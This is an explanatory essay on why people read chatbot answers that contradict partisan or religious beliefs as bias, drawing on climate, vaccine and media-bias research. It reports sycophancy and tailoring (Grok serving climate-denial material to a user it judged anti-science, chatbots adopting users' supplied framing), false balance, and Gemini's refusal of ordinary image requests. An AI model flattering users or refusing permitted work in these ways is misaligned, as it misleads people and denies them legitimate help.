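# Public backlash when AI systems contradict beliefs tied to political or religious identity, and what science controversies teach about it

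## Identity-linked beliefs and how chatbots come to contradict them

AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. People ask them about climate, vaccines, crime, the economy and elections, and some of the answers contradict beliefs those people hold as members of a party, faith or movement. Some then conclude that the chatbot is biased, and politicians and regulators have taken up the complaint. Science agencies, government statisticians and textbook publishers faced similar complaints long before chatbots existed.

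Climate debates on the social network X show how this happens. Users can tag Grok beneath any post and get a public answer, usually within seconds. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who spends time arguing with people there, described the result in a November 2025 essay, republished by Skeptical Science as *Consensus machines*. He wrote that users ask Grok scientific questions and in many cases don't get the answers they were looking for.

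Nalven (2026), in *AI models and their "knowledge" of climate change*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude "What is the main driver of climate change" and how certain the conclusion was. All three attributed it to human activity. ChatGPT's answer ended by stating that "human influence has significantly altered the climate system since the late 19th century". Nalven, who favours what he calls climate realism over "catastrophism", saw the answers as one school's assumptions presented as neutral fact. He proposed that the US government use its purchasing power to make developers change their models.

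### What makes a belief identity-linked

An identity-linked belief is a belief about the world that also signals membership of a party, faith or movement, so giving it up can damage a person's standing in the group. A Republican county official who comes to accept that fossil fuels are warming the planet may have to justify the change to colleagues, who would not care if the official changed their mind about the boiling point of ethanol.

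In the United States today, people who reject human-caused warming or the safety of routine vaccines are more often on the right. On the left, some environmentalists hold that genetically modified food is dangerous to eat, though scientific academies have reviewed the evidence and found the approved crops as safe as conventional ones. Many tenants' campaigners hold that rent control makes a whole city more affordable, while most economists who study it find that it helps current tenants but shrinks the supply of homes to rent. The evidence on rent control is less one-sided than the evidence on warming, and the effects depend on how a city designs the policy. Among some religious groups, rejecting evolution similarly signals belonging.

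Calling a belief identity-linked doesn't imply that it is true or false. Accepting human-caused warming is part of political identity for many Democrats, as rejecting it is for some Republicans, and the Democrats are right. The link between a belief and an identity can also form or fade over time. Before Covid-19, some Americans on both the left and the right refused vaccines, and refusal was a much weaker sign of how a person voted than it later became.

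Hausfather writes in the Skeptical Science essay that even Grok, whose developers have tried to push its output towards their own views, is surprisingly consistent in giving scientifically accurate answers on climate, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified organisms. The American public divides along ideological lines on these subjects, so accurate answers are bound to disappoint some people.

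### Questions of fact and questions of value

"Is the climate warming?" is a question of fact that temperature measurements can settle. "Should carbon be taxed?" is a question of value, though it also depends on facts such as how far a tax would cut emissions and who would pay. Two people who agree on all those facts can still disagree about the tax because one cares more about future generations or dislikes taxes more. A chatbot can get the first question right or wrong, while on the second it can lay out the considerations or take a side.

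A chatbot's answer often combines factual claims with recommendations. In 2025 reporters asked several chatbots "Is climate change an urgent threat to the planet?", and Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* printed the replies. ChatGPT's reply began by reporting expert opinion, saying that climate change "is widely recognized as an urgent and significant threat". Anyone can check that claim, although calling a threat "urgent" already involves a judgement about how much harm is too much. The reply continued, "Urgent action is required to mitigate emissions and adapt to its impacts," which is a recommendation that measurement alone cannot establish.

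Grok replied to the same question that the immediacy of the threat "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". This is defensible as a remark about values, since people weigh distant harms differently, but the same kind of hedging can misinform people about the facts. When Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, tried the question, Grok set the findings of NASA and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, against arguments that Dessler considered worn-out denial. This is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

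Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and present a value position as fact. On 1 May 2025 a user asked Grok why supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement liked its answers less as it got smarter. Grok's reply, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Has a Problem*, referred to "neutral takes, like affirming trans rights or debunking vaccine myths". Debunking a vaccine myth is a matter of evidence, but affirming a group's rights is a moral and political position, and a conservative could reasonably object to seeing it described as neutral.

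Nalven complains that chatbots treat policy positions as settled facts. That criticism applies fairly well to "urgent action is required," but not to the ChatGPT passage he quotes, which contains only statements about what has warmed the climate and how widely scientists agree. He also distinguishes observations, such as the rise in carbon dioxide, from projections, such as the temperature in 2100. That distinction concerns certainty, which is still a factual matter, so an answer that expressed the same confidence in both would be inaccurate even if it contained no politics.

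### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes its answer piece by piece, choosing likely continuations of the text so far. Which continuations are likely depends on two stages of training and on the material the model is given when it answers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes an enormous body of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. The process adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, as well as it can. Statements that recur consistently in the text become more likely answers than rare ones. The model picks up expert consensus at this stage because journals, government reports, encyclopedias and newspapers repeat it. Nobody at the company needs to decide that the model should accept human-caused warming, though developers do choose which text to include and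 how heavily to weight it.

Hausfather and Nalven largely agree about this mechanism. The Skeptical Science essay calls models "consensus machines" but adds that the consensus "isn't a vote of experts", only what the data and later training make most probable. Nalven argues that models repeat the phrase "99% consensus" because it appears so often in their training text, without having checked it. Both descriptions are fair. They disagree over whether frequency in the text is a decent guide to the truth. On warming it is, because much of that text rests on decades of measurements that independent groups have checked against each other. On a subject that enthusiasts write about much more than specialists do, the most common statement could easily be a popular mistake.

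After pretraining, a model can continue a question about vaccines in the style of a medical textbook or a conspiracy forum. In post-training, developers supply example answers, have people or other AI systems compare alternatives, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This tends to narrow many plausible replies to one, which usually moves the model further towards mainstream views.

A developer's choices have their most direct effect here. OpenAI's published rulebook, the Model Spec, asks for "factual accuracy and reliability" and also for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Someone has to decide which sources are reliable and which viewpoints are significant. Anthropic rewards Claude for showing certain traits, including answering so that "someone could neither identify me as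 being a conservative nor liberal", as quoted in *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. A model can do that when it discusses carbon taxes. But when most of one party rejects a fact, a plain and correct answer may lead readers to guess a side, and the developer then has to choose whether the model should show the trait or state the fact.

**Retrieved sources.** Many chatbots also search the web before answering and add the passages they find to the model's input, which can override what the model learned in training. When the search returns scientific papers and agency reports, scientific consensus can reach the answer through them as well as through training. The developer decides which sources to search and how to rank them. Google's search page listed the Environmental Protection Agency and the NRDC, an environmental campaign group, among the sources for its answer to Nalven's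 question. Grok draws on posts from X, where, as Scientific American notes, climate denial is common.

Users can also supply sources. Nalven gave the three chatbots four documents sceptical of the mainstream framing, including a 2025 Department of Energy report by Judith Curry, John Christy, Steven Koonin and others. All three adopted the language of climate realism, though according to their own responses they could not carry it over to other users. Nalven concedes that the test was informal and that the shift "proves nothing about truth". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, may partly explain the shift. Information about the user can have a similar effect without any documents. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) described an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness in which Grok gave climate-denial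 material to a user it took to be anti-science. This qualifies Hausfather's finding that Grok is consistent, because two people who ask it the same question may get different answers.

**The system prompt.** Finally, the operator gives the model standing instructions, which come before the user's message in every conversation. Anthropic uses them to give the model explicit rules on political neutrality in each chat on its own site. The operator decides what the system prompt says, so it reflects expert consensus only if someone writes that in. It is also much easier to change than the model itself, and xAI changed Grok's in 2025. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks its own first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's.

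### Accuracy, even-handedness and slant

A model is accurate when the factual claims in its answers agree with the best available evidence, and even-handed when it treats opposing political positions with equal care. It can be one without being the other, and the companies' published tests of political bias mostly concern even-handedness.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. A model scores badly if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, but two equally polished essays score well even if both get the number of insured people wrong. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's test, which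 has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five wordings, from charged liberal to charged conservative, and a second model grades the answers for faults such as personal opinion and one-sided coverage.

Measured slant is the political lean that a stated test detects in a source's answers, and it depends on the test used. Anthropic acknowledged this when it released its own test, saying there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Perceived slant is the lean that people see in the answers, and researchers find it by asking them.

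People can see an accurate answer as biased. In 2025 Grok stated that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly" than left-wing violence since 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the statement as true and lists it among the answers that frustrated Musk and his supporters. The statement recommends no policy, but it makes one side look worse, and a reader on that side may wonder what the chatbot left out. That suspicion has some basis, since OpenAI itself warns that bias can show in framing and selective evidence even when every fact is correct. Checking whether the same chatbot is as blunt when the facts embarrass the other side is fairer than judging it by a single answer.

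Accuracy is also sometimes hard to determine. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, summarise a study by Renault and colleagues, who hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that users had asked about. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. Questions about warming and vaccine safety have well-established answers, but many of the questions people argue about online do not.

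### How many people ask, and what for

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, in answer to a slightly different question.

| Activity | Share of US adults, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read AI summaries above search results | 60% |
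| Use chatbots to search for information | 42% |
| Use chatbots for medical advice | 20% |
| Use chatbots to get news | 13% |

The people who search for information could be looking up anything from recipes to election law, so these numbers give only an upper limit on political use. The search summaries matter because they reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot. Use is almost identical across the parties, at 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, including those who lean toward each party. ChatGPT has by far the largest audience, at 44% of adults, compared with 8% for Grok.

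Grok's answers are public, though, which makes them unusually easy to study and argue about. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. In 17.8% of them the user wanted a claim verified, and 38% touched on politics. Wack and Warren collected "is this true?" requests from early 2026, most of which come from people who doubt the post. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true, so doubters were about as likely to be told they were wrong as right. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source, so someone who disliked the verdict usually had little to judge it by except their opinion of Grok.

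The wider sequence begins when a person gets an unwelcome answer and judges the chatbot biased. Politicians make the accusation publicly, and governments write rules against slanted AI. Companies see a market for models that suit one side. Under pressure from regulators and customers, developers change what their models say, and the new answers contradict other people's beliefs. The sequence can stop at any point, and it often stops at the first because the person believes the answer or moves on.

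## Why an unwelcome answer is read as bias

Suppose a conservative who thinks left-wing violence is the greater danger reads Grok's 2025 statement that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly, and replies that the chatbot is biased. The same reply could come from social pressure or from an effort to get the facts right. Calling Grok biased may be a way to avoid the awkwardness of agreeing with it among friends who think otherwise. But if everything the reader has read until now points the other way, a faulty chatbot can also seem more likely than a mistake in all of that.

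### Judging experts by their conclusions

Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence and experts in a way that protects one's standing in a group. One person's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose them friends or an election. *Is ideologically motivated reasoning rational?*, a post on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group led by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, argues that on such issues it makes sense for people to process information so that their beliefs match their group's. The group needn't be a political party. Another post on the site, *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, questions whether many ordinary people define themselves by ideology at all, and treats political outlook as a rough indicator of whom they share ties and values with.

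In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested how this affects trust in experts among about 1,500 US adults. Participants imagined that a friend was making up their mind about climate change and planned to read a book by a particular scientist, whom the researchers had invented. They saw the scientist's photograph and a CV listing a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The CV was the same in both versions of the experiment, but some participants read an excerpt from the book that called warming a serious and established danger, while others read one that called the evidence inconclusive.

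When the author described warming as dangerous in the excerpt, 88% of "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility, agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Only 23% of "hierarchical individualists", who favour traditional authority and self-reliance, agreed. When the author expressed doubt, the hierarchical individualists were much more likely than the egalitarian communitarians to accept the author as an expert. Kahan and colleagues found similar patterns for nuclear waste disposal and laws on carrying concealed guns.

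If people mainly count those who agree with them as experts, each side can sincerely believe that most experts are on its side. An answer that cites "most scientists" may then do little to resolve the disagreement, because the reader has different scientists in mind.

### The hostile media effect

People on opposite sides of a dispute can watch the same news report and each find it slanted against their own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. The classic experiment used coverage of a massacre in September 1982, when Christian militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. People argued bitterly over how much blame belonged to Israel, whose army had moved into the area. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network coverage. The students rated it from 1 (strongly biased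 against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favour), with 5 meaning fair.

| | Pro-Israeli students (68) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab students (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias rating | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel seen as favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel seen as unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

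Neutral students who knew more about the conflict gave ratings about midway between those of the two camps. The neutral group as a whole looks closer to the pro-Israeli students because of the neutrals who knew little about the conflict.

Vallone and colleagues identify two mechanisms. First, someone who thinks the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side will find a balanced account unfair, even if they agree with everyone else about what it contained. Second, the two camps disagreed about the contents, giving different counts of favourable and unfavourable references. When the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences, the camps still gave clearly different ratings of bias, so both mechanisms seem to have contributed.

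People are sometimes right to object to balance. When Andrew Dessler objected to Grok's false balance on climate, he too was comparing an account with his own view of what the evidence supports, but he was right because the evidence on warming is lopsided. A complaint of bias can only be as good as the complainant's understanding of the evidence, which they usually can't check independently.

Group loyalty is not the only possible explanation for the Stanford result. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. Vallone and colleagues allow a "relatively cognitive interpretation" of this, in which people who know more about a conflict can think of more things that the broadcast left out. But the more knowledgeable students also tended to be more emotionally involved (the correlation was 0.74), so the experiment couldn't cleanly separate the effects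 of knowledge from those of emotional involvement.

The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% of them said the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants still cared much about the campaign. Later researchers have found the effect in many countries and on many subjects, but most people who get an answer about a subject they don't care about will probably never wonder whether the source is against them.

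Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans sometimes accuse the media of bias simply because they hope for kinder coverage, and that the accusation is sometimes correct.

### Rejecting a problem because of its solution

A fact may also be unwelcome because of what people expect to follow from it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people doubt a problem more when they dislike the usual remedy. In their climate experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, together with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other government regulation, 22% of Republicans said they expected at least 3.2 degrees of warming. When the policy relied on the free market, for instance through green technology,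 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

The effect also appeared on the left. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, people who supported gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Campbell and Kay conclude that Republicans' greater scepticism about environmental science "may be partly attributable" to the popular solutions. That caution seems right, because each experiment had 120 to 188 participants and the gap between 22% and 55% probably comes from a few dozen Republicans per condition.

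If the effect carries over to chatbots, a reader who thinks ChatGPT's call for urgent action on climate change means taxes and regulation may also reject the expert opinion that came before it.

### How trust can fall without any motive

All the behaviour described so far could occur without a wish to protect an identity. Someone who cares only about the truth should also trust a source less when it contradicts something they have good reason to believe. For example, a grown man would doubt a bathroom scale that showed his weight as 20 kilos.

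Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Let H be a claim such as "violent crime in this city rose last year", and suppose a chatbot answers that H is false. The reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the chatbot is reliable, in which case it is right 95% of the time, and a 30% chance that it is slanted, in which case it answers that H is false 90% of the time, whether or not H is true. Before seeing the answer, the reader considers H equally likely to be true whichever kind of chatbot it is.

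A believer who starts out giving H a probability of 0.9 and a doubter who starts at 0.1 now read the same denial of H. Four situations could have produced it, because there are two kinds of source and H is either true or false. The probability of each situation is the probability of that kind of source, times the probability that H is true or false, times the chance that such a source would then deny H.

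| Source | H | Believer (starts at 0.9) | Doubter (starts at 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0315 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0035 |
| Reliable | False | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0665 | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.5985 |
| Slanted | True | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.2430 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.0270 |
| Slanted | False | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.0270 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.2430 |
| Any denial | | 0.3680 | 0.8720 |

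Bayes' rule divides the probability of the denial cases that fit a conclusion by the total probability of a denial. The believer's trust in the chatbot falls from 0.70 to (0.0315 + 0.0665) ÷ 0.3680, or about 0.27. Their belief in H falls from 0.90 to (0.0315 + 0.2430) ÷ 0.3680, or about 0.75. The doubter's trust goes from 0.70 to 0.6020 ÷ 0.8720, or about 0.69. The believer loses most of their trust in the chatbot and the doubter loses almost none, though both started with the same trust and did the arithmetic correctly.

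The reason is clearer in odds, which are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds that the source is reliable = old odds × (chance that a reliable source denies H ÷ chance that a slanted source denies H)

The believer expects a reliable source to deny H 14% of the time and a slanted one to deny it 90% of the time, so the believer takes a denial as strong evidence of slant. The doubter learns little about the source from a denial, because the doubter expects one 86% of the time from a reliable source and 90% from a slanted one. Economists have used much the same calculation to model newspapers that cater to their readers' opinions.

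The direction of the suspected slant matters too. Suppose the believer had instead suspected the chatbot of being slanted towards H, and expected a slanted version to deny H only 10% of the time. The denial would then have raised their trust from 0.70 to about 0.77, because it went against the expected slant.

The calculation doesn't excuse every accusation of bias. If the believer was wrong about H from the start, they can do the arithmetic correctly and still lose trust in a chatbot that gave an accurate answer. The calculation also doesn't allow the believer to dismiss the answer altogether. Someone who ignores the answer because a chatbot that denies H must be slanted will stay at 0.90. They should move to 0.75, because there is still a 0.27 chance that the chatbot is reliable.

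### Why it is hard to tell the explanations apart

In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, people's opinion of the scientist changed even though the scientist's credentials stayed the same. Identity protection could explain this, but so could prior belief. Hierarchical individualists tended to doubt the danger of warming before they saw the excerpt, so a book that calls warming a grave danger contradicted their own belief as well as their group's. Someone with the same doubts but no group to please might also have rated the author lower.

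Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that two standard experimental designs change other things that affect reasoning along with the political motive. In "outcome switching", which Kahan and colleagues used, researchers describe the same method or expert as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In "party cues", they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Switching the conclusion also changes how plausible it seems, and switching the party changes how reliable the information seems. A person may have sensible reasons to trust one party more on a given subject.

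Solution aversion is a little harder to explain away, because the forecast of 3.2 degrees stayed the same and only the policy changed, and a carbon tax isn't evidence about how sensitive the climate is. Even so, Republicans may have taken the policy as a hint about who wrote the statement, and trusted an apparent campaigner for regulation less than an apparent supporter of free markets. The experiment would need to keep the author's identity the same across conditions to rule this out.

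The calculation with Bayes' rule also explains only part of the hostile media experiment. It explains why people distrust a broadcast that contradicts them. But it assumes that everyone agrees about what the source said, so it doesn't explain why pro-Israeli students judged 57% of the references to Israel unfavourable, while pro-Arab students judged 26% unfavourable. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to attacks on their own side, or remember them better because nobody on screen rebutted them, but they leave the question open.

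Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress that researchers need an optimal model to measure bias against, because their intuitions about what an unbiased person would do can differ from what probability theory prescribes. In the example above, the believer's loss of trust follows from the theorem, even though most people would probably call it biased to trust a source less purely because of its conclusion.

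Clearer evidence would come from a message that is pleasant or unpleasant but tells a truth-seeking reader nothing about the source. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, constructed one. Participants first guessed a number on a political subject, such as a crime statistic. The guess was meant to be their median, the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher, or lower, than their guess. The source of the message was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to judge which.

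Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below their guess expects a truthful source and a lying source to say "higher" equally often. Hearing "higher" should therefore not change how much they trust the source. But Thaler found that participants' trust followed their political motives on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

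This is better evidence of a motive than switching conclusions can provide, but it depends on people reporting their medians honestly. If Republicans expected more crime than they admitted in their guess, they would have ordinary reasons to believe a source that said "higher". The experiment also doesn't show that the motive was fear of losing friends. People may just enjoy believing that their party understands the world. Because the design removes the rational reasons for distrust, it can't measure how much everyday distrust they explain.

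Researchers have also studied whether people who reason better are more biased. According to *Is ideologically motivated reasoning rational?*, people who are better at understanding technical information use that ability to fit their beliefs more closely to their group's, so opposing groups disagree more as their understanding of science rises. *Bayesian or biased?* tested a related prediction by comparing people's beliefs after new political information with those an unbiased Bayesian would hold. It measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored higher ended up closer to the Bayesian benchmark, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias. This is evidence against the stronger claims that analytic skill makes partisans more biased, but it doesn't show that skilled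 partisans are unbiased. Wide gaps between well-informed people on each side may come largely from their prior beliefs.

The two explanations can also be true of the same person. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) presents a formal model of people who want to reach one conclusion and adjust connected beliefs to make it plausible. Someone who wants to think well of a politician can't easily do so while trusting a newspaper that reports the politician's failures, so they come to think worse of the newspaper. Their desire concerns the politician, and they reach the lower opinion of the newspaper by ordinary inference. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) also builds a model of motivated reasoning on Bayesian foundations, and notes that most theories of it exist only in words. The dispute has lasted partly for this reason, since a theory that gives no numbers can fit almost any loss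 of trust.

On the present evidence, motives do affect whom people trust, but a complaint of bias doesn't reveal whether a motive produced it.

### Corrections rarely backfire

If identity protection were strong enough, contradicting people might make them hold a false belief more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Students read a mock news article containing a misleading political claim, and some versions also included a correction. One article quoted President George W. Bush on the danger that Iraq might pass weapons to terrorists, and its correction cited an official report that Iraq had had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. About a third of conservatives who read the article without the correction believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the invasion, compared with nearly two-thirds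 of those who read the correction. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also backfired among conservatives.

The result became famous, though the evidence was thin. The Iraq finding rested on a few dozen conservative students, and when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test with a somewhat different article, the correction did not strengthen the belief among conservatives as a whole. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research failed to persuade liberals, but it didn't make them believe the claim more.

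Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), running five experiments with more than 10,000 participants and 52 issues, many chosen because people were likely to resist correction. They found no correction that reliably made people more wrong. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the correction embarrassed a politician on their own side. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, likewise found no backlash in three large experiments that gave people evidence against their political views. Nyhan has since written that corrections usually make beliefs at least modestly more accurate, and that false beliefs last mainly because the improvement fades or because politicians and media keep repeating the more agreeable version.

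Participants in these experiments are paid to read the correction, whereas a person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can close the window. Still, the results suggest that accurate answers don't usually entrench error.

The worked example helps to reconcile these results with the ones about trust, because the believer both moved towards the chatbot's answer and became much more suspicious of the chatbot. People behave in a similar way when they read political arguments. They rate the ones they agree with as stronger, but their opinions still shift with the direction and quality of the evidence. So people often accept a correction, at least in part, and still think less of its source.

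The lost trust weakens the next correction. Suppose the believer, whose trust is now 0.27, asks the same chatbot about an unrelated claim that they also believe with probability 0.9, and the chatbot denies that one too. Their belief in the new claim falls only to about 0.87, compared with 0.75 after the first denial, and their trust in the chatbot falls to about 0.05.

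## How a source of facts comes to be seen as belonging to one party

In the worked example, the believer lost trust in a chatbot after it contradicted them. Many people who think a newspaper, university or chatbot favours the other party have had no such experience and have only heard the claim from others. Usually a few users post an embarrassing chatbot answer, and a prominent person presents it as proof of a wider bias. News outlets then report that person's claim. After enough repetition, people take the source's politics for granted and stop asking for examples.

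"Elite cue" is political scientists' term for a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about what members of the group should think. Following cues is reasonable, since people don't have time to audit a chatbot, but it changes how they treat answers they haven't yet seen. Suppose a politician persuades someone that a chatbot has a 40% chance of being reliable, when they would otherwise have said 70%. The person then asks the chatbot about a claim on which they have no opinion, so they start with a 50% belief that it's true. The chatbot denies the claim. With the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, their belief falls to 38%. Without the politician's warning, it would have fallen to 25%. This is source discounting, which means giving a message less weight because of what one believes about who sent it. If the chatbot was reliable, the warning has made the person less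 accurate on a subject where they weren't defending their side's position.

### How conservatives lost trust in science

The best-known case is the decline in American conservatives' trust in science, which the sociologist Gordon Gauchat traced in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012). He used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. In 1974, 48% of conservatives had a great deal of confidence, a higher share than among liberals or moderates. By 2010 about 35% did, the lowest share of the three groups, while confidence among liberals and moderates had barely changed.

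The decline was steepest among better-educated conservatives, so ignorance of science is a poor explanation. Educated people follow politics more closely and hear more of what their leaders think. Gauchat also suggested that conservatives had once associated science with the space race and came to associate it with environmental regulation. That resembles solution aversion, but directed at a whole institution. However, the survey interviewed different people each time, and the kind of people who called themselves conservative changed between 1974 and 2010. Some of the decline may have come from religious and southern voters who already had doubts about science and began to call themselves conservative.

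The gap has since widened. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in science fell from 72% in 1975 to 45% in 2021, while among Democrats it rose from 67% to 79%. The Pew Research Center uses a lower threshold, asking whether people have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 85% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats did. By October 2024, the figures were 66% and 88%. About two-thirds of Republicans therefore still trusted scientists, more than talk of a "war on science" would suggest.

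Climate change shows how cues can make a source of facts seem to belong to one party. In the late 1990s, just under half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The evidence had grown stronger over that period, so the drop among Republicans wasn't a response to the science.

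Sceptical think tanks and fossil fuel companies campaigned to spread doubt about climate change, but the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of American news coverage and found that these organised sceptics took up less of it than politicians did. *Party Cues in the News* (2021) reports that the politicians in climate stories were often Democrats urging action, and that Republican scepticism tended to rise after such messages became more common. On this account, many Republican voters learned their position by noticing that Democrats were on the other side. Evidence about timing can't rule out that some third development drove both the coverage and the opinions. But the findings suggest that aiendly politician's endorsement may not always help a scientific finding. Al Gore, for example, may have persuaded Democrats that warming was urgent but also led Republicans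 to see it as a Democratic cause.

### When the source takes a side

Scientists did not choose most of those associations. But in October 2020, the editors of *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang measured the effects of the endorsement in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (2023).

In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited more than 4,000 Americans who had supported Biden or Donald Trump and randomly assigned them to read about either *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden or the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* as much less informed and less impartial than those who read about the design. Zhang then offered participants articles on Covid-19 vaccines, and reading about the endorsement cut Trump supporters' requests for *Nature*'s articles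 by more than a third. It also somewhat lowered their trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

Both groups were offered the same *Nature* articles about vaccines. They differed only in what they knew about the editors' politics, and that was enough to make some participants turn down information about a disease that was then killing hundreds of Americans a day. Their loss of trust may have been rational, because readers can learn something from an endorsement about the people who select the articles. Zhang measured reactions within a single survey, so it isn't clear how long they last. *Nature*'s editors replied in 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when necessary. They may have had good reasons to speak, but Zhang's results suggest that the endorsement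 lost them readers they wanted to reach and did little for Biden.

### The Gemini images

The first chatbot incident to reach a mass audience came in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini found that it drew America's Founding Fathers as people of several races. Asked for a German soldier from 1943, it could produce pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniform. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people.

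Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people because image generators tend to fall back on stereotypes. He said the company had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the results were unacceptable.

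The conservatives who complained were right that the pictures were historically false, and the errors came from a choice Google had made about diversity. Their complaint differs from one about an accurate answer on climate or vaccines, although people often cite both as examples of the same bias. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, treats the images as the moment when the public first noticed that AI could have political biases. Elon Musk had been warning about "woke" AI since late 2022, but the pictures were much easier to share than an argument about training.

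They also lasted longer than the fault. Seventeen months later, Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing that still cited altered pictures of the Founding Fathers. The same day, he told technology executives that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, a charge that by then covered the whole industry.

A later episode shows how quickly a cue can spread. According to the conservative outlet Blaze News, a user of X posted a screenshot in which Claude, asked to describe "white pride" and "black pride" in one word each, answered "Racism" and "Empowerment". Reporters at the outlet got the same replies, and "heritage" for "brown pride". When another user called Claude racist, Musk replied "Yes", and the post drew more than 13 million views in under seven hours.

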